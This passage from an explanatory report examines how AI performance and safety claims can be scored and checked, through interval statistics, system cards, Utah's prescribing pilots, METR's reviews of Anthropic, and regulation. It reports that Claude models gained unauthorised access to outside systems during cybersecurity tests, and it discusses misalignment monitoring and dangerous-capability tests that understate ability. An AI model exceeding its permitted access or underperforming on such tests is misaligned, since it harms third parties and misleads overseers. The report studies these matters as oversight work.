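A standard formula that treats the 1,200 emails as one random sample gives a 90% interval of only ±1.8 points around 82%. But suppose the pass rates at the 12 shops had a standard deviation of 6 points. With *s* for that standard deviation and *k* for the number of shops, the interval for one more shop is

± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*) = ± 1.80 × 6 × 1.04 ≈ ± 11 points,

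where *t* is a standard multiplier that depends on *k*. The company needs an interval about six times as wide because it is predicting the result at a new shop, not estimating the average over many emails.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, performance on all the similar questions the test might have contained. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gets each of the other 40 right half the time, for an average of 80%. Running the test 100 times instead of once reduces the standard error of its benchmark accuracy from 3.2 points to 0.3. The standard error of its generalised accuracy falls only from 4.0 points to 2.5, because every run uses the same sample of 100 questions.

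NIST's *New Report* points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. An average can also hide inconsistency. In one of the report's examples, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but their answers to the same question varied more from run to run on the second task.

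Many researchers publish no interval. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that only 16% of the 445 benchmarks it reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

An interval also can't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how it does with larger numbers, even if it answered many such questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, therefore recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators define what they are measuring, list what they have left out, and justify the test's relevance to real uses. The guidance does not cover how to interpret the results, which any launch claim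 has to do.

### Scoring yes-or-no claims

Some claims either hold or fail, such as "the assistant will pass more often than your own staff". The usual way to score them is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Each claim scores (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the claim holds, 0 if it fails), and the Brier score is the average across claims. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

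Suppose a developer makes five claims with 90% confidence and three of them hold. Each success scores 0.01 and each failure 0.81, so the average is 0.33. The developer would have done better by saying 50% every time. If it had said 60%, it would have scored 0.24.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If a claim's true chance of holding is *q*, its expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is lowest when the developer states *p* = *q*. Presenting a 60% chance as 90% adds 0.09 to the expected score.

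The first term depends only on how uncertain the claim is, so a developer can get an excellent score by making claims that are almost certain to be true. A fair comparison would score two developers on the same questions, or measure each developer's score against that of an outside forecaster who judged the same claims.

### Scoring intervals

A claim with an interval holds if the later result falls inside it, and the share of claims that hold is the developer's coverage. If a calibrated developer issues 20 claims with 90% intervals, about 18 should hold, though the number could easily be a little lower by chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that 16 or fewer hold is about 13%, but the chance that 11 or fewer hold is only about 6 in 100,000.

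Claims from one developer often aren't independent. Suppose a developer makes five claims about each of four models, and all the claims about a model hold or fail together. Even if each claim has a 90% chance of holding, ten or fewer of the 20 will hold about 5% of the time. A convincing record therefore needs claims about many models.

The direction of the misses shows what is wrong with the claims. In these invented records, a higher result is better:

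| Developer | Claims that held | Results below the interval | Results above the interval | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 9 | 0 | Optimism |
| B | 11 | 5 | 4 | Intervals too narrow |
| C | 18 | 1 | 1 | None apparent |

If misses were equally likely on either side, all nine of A's would fall on the low side only 1 time in 512. A should therefore lower its claims. If its intervals are typically ±8 points, it should move them down by about 7 points and can leave their width alone. B should instead widen its intervals, to about 2.2 times their current width if errors are roughly normal. Coverage alone would not show that the two developers need different corrections. For error rates and other measures where lower is better, results fall above the interval when the claim is too optimistic.

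### Correcting a claim by its reference class

A buyer can use the record of past claims to correct a new one. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky recommended that forecasters look at how similar cases turned out as well as the details of their own. Flyvbjerg later developed this advice into reference class forecasting, a procedure for transport projects. Costs in the projects described earlier averaged 28% above the estimates, so a planner with a typical new estimate of $100 million would budget $128 million.

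The buyer of an AI product collects claims about similar products and subtracts each product's result from its claim. Suppose ten earlier assistants fell short of their claims by 4, 9, 12, −2, 7, 15, 6, 10, 3 and 6 percentage points, where −2 means one did better than its developer claimed. The average shortfall is 7 points and the standard deviation is 4.8. If the developer of a new assistant claims 85%, the buyer should expect about 78%, with a 90% interval from 69% to 87%. The chance that the assistant reaches 85% is only about 10%.

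Subtracting points makes less sense for claims close to 100%, because it would turn a claimed failure rate of 1% into 8%. Comparing failure rates works better for such claims. If earlier products failed twice as often as their developers claimed, a claim of 99% becomes 98%.

A reference class of earlier systems is a poor guide if the cause of their errors no longer applies. In Michigan's evaluation, Epic's first sepsis model had an AUC at least 0.13 below the range Epic had reported. A hospital that subtracted 0.13 from Epic's figures for the second version would have expected an AUC of 0.70 to 0.73, but researchers found 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had changed its definition of sepsis, and the hospitals had retrained the model on their own records. Subtracting 0.13 also relies on a single earlier product, which is far too small a reference class.

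AI models change so quickly that buyers often have to choose between a few recent claims and a larger set that is partly out of date. There may be only three or four claims about recent models, but going back several years brings in models that failed for reasons developers have since fixed. It helps to choose cases by the source of the error. For instance, if earlier models fell short of their claims because automatic marking was lenient, those cases are relevant to a new model whose developer still uses the same marking.

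The correction will be too large if most products in the class were investigated because they fell short of expectations. Developers might also add 7 points to their claims if they know that buyers will subtract 7. Scoring the claims before correction discourages this, because the added points make the developer's record worse.

### Model cards and system cards

Developers already publish documents that could include testable claims. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a model card, a short description of its performance and intended use. The card gives the model's version, intended users, out-of-scope uses and performance measures. A template in the software package mlr3fairness also calls for confidence intervals "when possible". Model cards therefore cover much of what a testable claim needs, but they mainly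 record past test results. They have no separate entry for a comparator or for a prediction that later results could contradict.

Leading AI companies now publish reports on their models, often called system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 requirements for the parts of these reports that cover tests of chemical and biological abilities. The requirements include stating the exact model version, the number of questions and runs, a measure of uncertainty, human results for comparison, and what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. Most of the requirements would also suit ordinary capability claims.

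STREAM also provides sample wording. In one example, a developer commits in advance to treating a score below 60% as strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting, and a higher score as only minor evidence that it has that skill. However, a report can fully meet the standard even if its tests are poor, because STREAM assesses only how well developers describe them.

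Reed and colleagues, all of whom helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report and seven by none. No report specified what would prove its conclusions wrong. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but not the human experts' score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' score but not confidence intervals. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they show what the companies chose to disclose without it.

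*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, suggests that independent checks are rare. It compiled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same measure in only 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 52% of them. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error.

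In the survey, 96.5% of results also lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum answer length. This matters less to a buyer, who can test the product with its default settings. The lack of advance predictions is a bigger obstacle to scoring. The survey's database has a field for a link to a plan registered before the test, and it was empty for every benchmark, though the researchers may have missed some plans.

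### Vague claims and overly modest ones

A developer could protect its record by making only vague claims, because nobody can score "transforms your customer service". The scorer should therefore publish both the score and the share of the developer's launch claims that were testable. Suppose a developer makes 20 claims, five are testable, and all five hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, all five would still hold 17% of the time, so the perfect record is weak evidence of good calibration.

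The scorer can also test a vague claim by asking buyers what they take it to mean. If shop managers who read the slogan about customer emails typically expect 90% of answers to pass, the scorer can compare that figure with the results. A developer who thinks this is unfair can publish its own figure. This test is weaker than a test of an explicit claim because the answer depends on whom the scorer asks.

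Developers could also claim too little. A developer who always gave an interval from 10% to 100% would tell buyers almost nothing, even though the interval would almost always hold. Detecting this from coverage takes many claims, because a calibrated developer's 90% intervals would all hold 12% of the time over 20 claims, but only 0.2% of the time over 60.

A better remedy is the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For a 90% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the result missed the interval. Lower scores are better. Suppose three developers predict the pass rate of the same assistant, and the result is 74%.

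| Interval | Width | Distance missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 6 | 130 |
| 66% to 84% | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 10% to 100% | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The score penalises both the overconfident developer and the one who says almost nothing.

A cautious claim can still be useful if the developer labels it as a minimum. A buyer that needs at least 70% of answers to pass cares more about the minimum than the expected result. The developer should state how confident it is in the minimum, and buyers should not compare that minimum with a competitor's expected result.

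Competition usually discourages developers from claiming too little, because they would lose customers. The incentive reverses in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score makes a model look safer to release. STREAM asks developers to describe how they tried to bring out a model's full ability, since poor instructions or missing tools can make it seem weaker than it is. If a developer's models repeatedly score above the predicted interval in these tests, they are more capable of causing harm than the developer predicted, and it has been overestimating their safety.

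## Institutions that could keep claims honest

A developer has little reason to publish a claim that others can check against results unless customers, regulators or courts demand one. Some of the arrangements below create that demand, and others limit the damage an inflated claim can do before outcome data are available.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Cause of overestimation it addresses |
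|---|---|---|
| Staged release | In use in Utah | Too few outcomes at launch |
| Approval that expires | Proposed for US medical AI | Approvals that nobody reviews |
| Outside review of unpublished evidence | In use at Anthropic, voluntarily | Developers who choose which results to publish |
| Duty to report | US crash reports required, mileage reports only proposed | Outcome data that only the maker holds |
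| Duty to declare accuracy | EU law, due to start in December 2027 | Missing or vague claims |
| Action against misleading claims | In use in the United States | Claims without evidence |
| Liability and warranties | Liability law exists, warranties depend on the contract | Sellers who lose nothing when a claim fails |

### Staged release

In a staged release, a company starts with few users and close supervision, then adds users and loosens supervision as evidence comes in. An inflated claim does less harm this way, because fewer people rely on it before anyone has checked it.

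Utah began a one-year pilot of this kind on 5 October 2026. Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults based on photographs of their faces and their answers to health questions. It can choose only from a fixed list of skin treatments and does not handle severe acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

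Suppose the physicians find no serious errors. By the rule of three, or its exact version, such a record supports only modest conclusions:

| Patients without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing an error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |

If the service went on to treat 20,000 people, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 120 serious errors.

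A record with no disagreements might also be a bad sign. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance of them disagreeing with none would be under 2%. If physicians accepted all 100, either the system had improved or they were approving too readily.

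Utah could measure how often the reviewing physicians catch errors by mixing some deliberately wrong prescriptions into their queue. If the physicians caught only 60% of these, 500 reviews that found no errors would provide as much evidence as about 300 perfectly reliable ones, and the upper bound on the system's error rate would rise from 0.6% to 1%. Some physicians could also choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice. Neither check would show whether patients' skin improved. Utah would have to ask the patients weeks later to learn that.

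Small pilots are much better at testing everyday accuracy. An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. The company says the system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A system that agreed with physicians 99% of the time would have four or fewer disagreements in 250 cases about 89% of the time. One that agreed 96% of the time would do so only about 3% of the time. So 250 cases are enough to tell a 99% system from a 96% one, if the state publishes the counts.

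The weekly sample has to catch faults that appear later. Suppose the system writes 400 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and a software update makes 2% of prescriptions wrong. Each week's sample has a 33% chance of including a wrong one, so the fault would take about three weeks to catch on average, and about 24 patients would get the wrong treatment. That many errors may be acceptable for acne creams but not for blood thinners.

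Strict stages can also block good systems. If Utah stopped a pilot at the first serious error, a system with a serious error rate of 1% would have a 63% chance of being stopped within 100 patients, even if physicians made serious errors twice as often. A fairer rule would set the permitted number of errors beforehand, based on the physicians' error rate.

Patients may read more into the pilot than the state intends. In Bruce's headline, Utah "approves" the pilot, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stresses that an agreement with a company is not an endorsement or approval of its technology. The agreement temporarily changes how a particular state rule applies, and all other legal requirements still apply. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal law. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed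 FDA review before the pilot began.

### Approval that expires

Most approvals last until a regulator finds a reason to withdraw them. Tinglong Dai, a business professor at Johns Hopkins University, co-wrote the recall study described earlier. In Optometry Times' *Study suggests association between publicly traded companies selling AI-enabled medical devices* (2025), he calls for medical AI to have either proper human studies before launch or "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". Under the second option, approval would lapse by default, so the maker would have to collect outcome data to stay on the market.

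The FDA has not adopted approvals with an end date for AI devices, so there is no direct evidence of how well they would work. Its accelerated approval of drugs, which lets a drug onto the market while the maker runs a confirmatory trial, shows why it matters whether approval lapses by default. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, entered the market this way in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023 because the FDA had to complete a long process to withdraw it. An approval with an end date would have lapsed without that process.

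The time limit would have to suit the disease. Suppose a company claims that its mammography software finds 90% of cancers, and the regulator wants to know the true rate to within three percentage points. That would require a sample of about 384 cancers. At five cancers per 1,000 women, the company would need results from about 77,000 women, plus follow-up to find the cancers that the software missed. A large company could collect these results in a year. A company whose customers screened 15,000 women a year would need about five years, so a two-year approval would lapse before it had enough data, however good its software was.

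Evidence may also be most needed from small companies. Optometry Times reports that among recalled devices, 96.9% of those from smaller publicly traded companies had no reported clinical validation, compared with 77.7% for established public companies and 40% for private ones. These percentages cover only recalled devices, so they do not show how often small companies skip validation in general. A regulator could reduce the burden by letting companies pool data through a shared registry, or by renewing an approval for a limited number of hospitals while evidence accumulates.

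Expiry dates on approvals could also fail if regulators don't enforce them. Once hundreds of hospitals depend on a product, a regulator will find it hard to let the approval lapse and may keep extending the deadline.

### Outside review of unpublished evidence

Outside reviewers can correct for a developer's selection of evidence only if they see what the developer left out. METR, which ran the programming trial described above, has had this kind of access at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

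Anthropic claimed in an August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions. Claims about safety can be too favourable, just as claims about ability can. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the claim for METR using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

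The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. But the reviewers saw only the internal report, so they could not check whether it left anything out.

METR had much wider access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August to October, METR saw test scores of unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed staff. Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. Its private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that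 the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

Both versions of the report fit the same evidence, but a reader of the public one would have been more confident that the factor was below two. The difference mattered because faster research can count as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

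The public could not check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Most of its team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

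Preparing for an outside review can itself expose mistakes. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR later came across records the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It might have discovered the gap anyway, but the original count had already been public for weeks.

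Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic has since changed the terms. 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes an October arrangement that gives six METR staff nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, with no company veto over publication of their risk analysis. This partly answers the objection about authority, but Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily, and a developer with more to hide could decline to offer one.

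METR's reviews have nevertheless been critical, which suggests that it isn't only trying to please Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim about the risks of automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Better access would not solve this problem. An auditor can check whether 82% of answers passed a specified test, but can only give an opinion on whether risk is "low".

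### Duties to report

Reporting duties address the problem that the maker often holds the only outcome data. US carmakers have to report certain crashes but not mileage, so their reports cannot show crash rates. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in June 2026 to close this gap. Their letter, from Senator Markey's office, proposes that companies report:

- miles driven and the number of vehicles in use, with road types and operating conditions
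- the severity of each crash
- dangerous events without a crash, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus
- the data and methods behind any public safety claim.

The last item would reduce overestimation most directly. NHTSA does not require companies to validate their public safety statistics or submit them for independent checking. If Tesla had been required to file its method with its "ten times safer" claim, officials could have seen at once that Tesla had compared airbag crashes with tow-away crashes.

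Some of the senators' aims may not need new rules. The senators write that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts crash details as confidential, and that NHTSA's chief counsel already decides whether requests for confidentiality are justified.

Crash reports can mislead even when mileage is known. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* notes that companies differ in how much they learn about their own crashes, that first reports may be incomplete, and that several reports may describe the same crash. Suppose two fleets of equal size each have 100 crashes. If one company's sensors detect 95 of them and the other's detect 60, the second fleet appears to crash 37% less often. A reporting requirement then rewards the company that detects fewer of its crashes. Regulators can limit this problem by comparing the reports with police and insurance records.

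The paper proposes an "evaluation contract" for comparisons between systems. Before drawing a conclusion, the evaluator specifies the ability being evaluated, the outcome used to measure it, how much and under what conditions the system was used, how the data were produced, and what the system is being compared with. The proposal has no legal force, but NHTSA could ask for the same information whenever a company advertises a safety comparison.

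Reports are most useful when somebody can act on them. In November, California barred Waymo from freeways after incidents that injured nobody, which a reporting system that counted only injuries would have missed.

### Duties to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and which metrics were used to measure this (Article 15). High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and many medical devices. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. A maker that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

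Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. There is therefore no evidence yet of their effect on claims.

The rules address vague advertising, because a buyer can compare a declared figure with later results. They don't set a minimum accuracy or a common test, so makers still have a lot of freedom in what they declare. In the Boston test of a sepsis model described earlier, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which official definition of sepsis was used. A company could truthfully declare 0.94, and a hospital could not compare that figure with a rival's 0.85. Common definitions and test data for each use would fix much of this problem, though companies would then train their systems for the common test.

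Makers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products will also assess their own compliance. An authority may check the declared figure only after something has gone wrong.

### Action against misleading claims

Consumer-protection agencies can act against a false claim without first showing that the product is dangerous. The FTC's order against Workado, the seller of the AI-text detector, forbids unsupported accuracy claims but imposes no fine. The FTC's 2024 settlement with Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners, went further by giving some schools the right to cancel their contracts. The agency had alleged that Evolv misrepresented how well its scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless objects.

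California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers by what the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" implied. In December 2025 a judge ruled that Tesla had marketed its cars deceptively, and proposed a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department instead gave Tesla time to change its marketing. It dropped the threat of suspension in February 2026, when it announced that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market cars in California. Tesla went to court to overturn the finding of deceptive marketing.

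The name probably mattered, since drivers in the IIHS survey thought it was safer to let go of the wheel with "Autopilot" than with the other systems. But the remedy came more than a decade after Tesla introduced the name, and removing it from a website would not make owners who already used it forget it.

Late and mild penalties do little to deter companies. Suppose an inflated claim earns a company an extra $5 million in profit, and there is a 10% chance that a regulator will act. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million for the company to expect a loss from making the claim. An order that only forbids future claims lets the company keep the profit. Such an order may still deter other companies, because it can bring bad publicity and a company that breaks an FTC order can face substantial fines.

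Enforcement can also discourage honest claims. If regulators punish only specific figures that prove wrong, companies will go back to slogans that nobody can test. The FTC's standard partly avoids this because it depends on whether the company had adequate evidence when it made the claim. A developer that published a careful 90% interval would have a good defence if one result fell outside it.

### Liability and performance warranties

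A seller who has to pay when a system fails has a reason to find out how often it will fail. Liability law already provides some of this pressure. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019 and ordered it to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The driver had been using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and a court case over a single crash cannot establish how safe a system is on average.

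New EU rules treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable if a defect causes harm. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts judging whether a product is defective have to consider how the seller presented it, so a company that advertises more safety than its system provides could increase its own liability. The rules cover harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data. A customer whose AI assistant answers fewer emails than promised, but causes no such harm, has to rely on the contract.

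A performance warranty covers that kind of disappointment. Suppose a vendor charges $10,000 for an assistant and promises a full refund if fewer than 75% of 200 randomly chosen answers pass the customer's test. The pass rate varies between customers with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and random sampling adds further variation.

| True average pass rate | Chance of a refund | Expected cost to the vendor |
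|---|---|---|
| 82% | 14% | $1,400 |
| 70% | 77% | $7,700 |

The same promise costs the weaker vendor more than five times as much, so it will charge more, promise less or refuse to offer a warranty. Buyers can learn from any of these responses before there is outcome data. The warranty also gives an honest but optimistic vendor a reason to test its product at new customers' sites before launch.

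The two sides may still disagree about which answers pass, and a customer who wants a refund has a reason to mark harshly. An independent marker who does not know the threshold would help. A start-up may also go bankrupt before it pays the refund, so it would need insurance to cover the claim. A $10,000 refund would not make up for the assistant publishing a customer's medical records, so a warranty has to be combined with liability for severe harm.

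Staged release can include remedies and penalties. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, Utah's agreements with AI companies can provide for restitution to users, time to correct faults, and civil fines.

### What the safeguards cost

Testing costs burden small companies most because the costs barely depend on sales. A $200,000 outside evaluation takes 20% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $1 billion. If every product needed one, some useful systems would never reach the market, and large companies would face less competition. A regulator could instead scale the requirement to the number of users and the harm a failure could cause. A small company could then launch to only a few customers with little evidence and pay for a full evaluation out of later sales.

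If a product has to score well on some measure to stay on the market, people will also try to raise the score itself. Suppose physicians disagree with 40 of an AI system's 1,000 prescriptions, and 32 of those 40 are for the 200 hardest patients. If the system starts referring these 200 to a doctor, its agreement rate rises from 96% to 99%, although it has not become better at treating anyone. The referrals are good for patients, but someone who sees only the agreement rate will think the system has improved and may expect it to handle cases it now avoids. The company should report how many patients the system refers as well as how it does with the rest.

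Updates are a harder problem. A prescribing service that treats 300 patients a month and changes its model every month will never collect 500 cases on one version. If physicians had to approve the first 100 prescriptions after each update, they would supervise a third of all prescriptions indefinitely, and the company would have a reason to delay even updates that fix dangerous faults.

A workable compromise would be to tie supervision to how much each update changes the system's answers. After every update, the company could rerun a fixed set of old cases, including all past failures, and return to full supervision only if the new version's answers differed from the old version's in more than, say, 2% of them. Physicians would review the differing cases first. This would catch many new faults with little work, but it would miss any that the old cases did not cover, so the weekly sample would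 have to continue for as long as the company kept changing the system.
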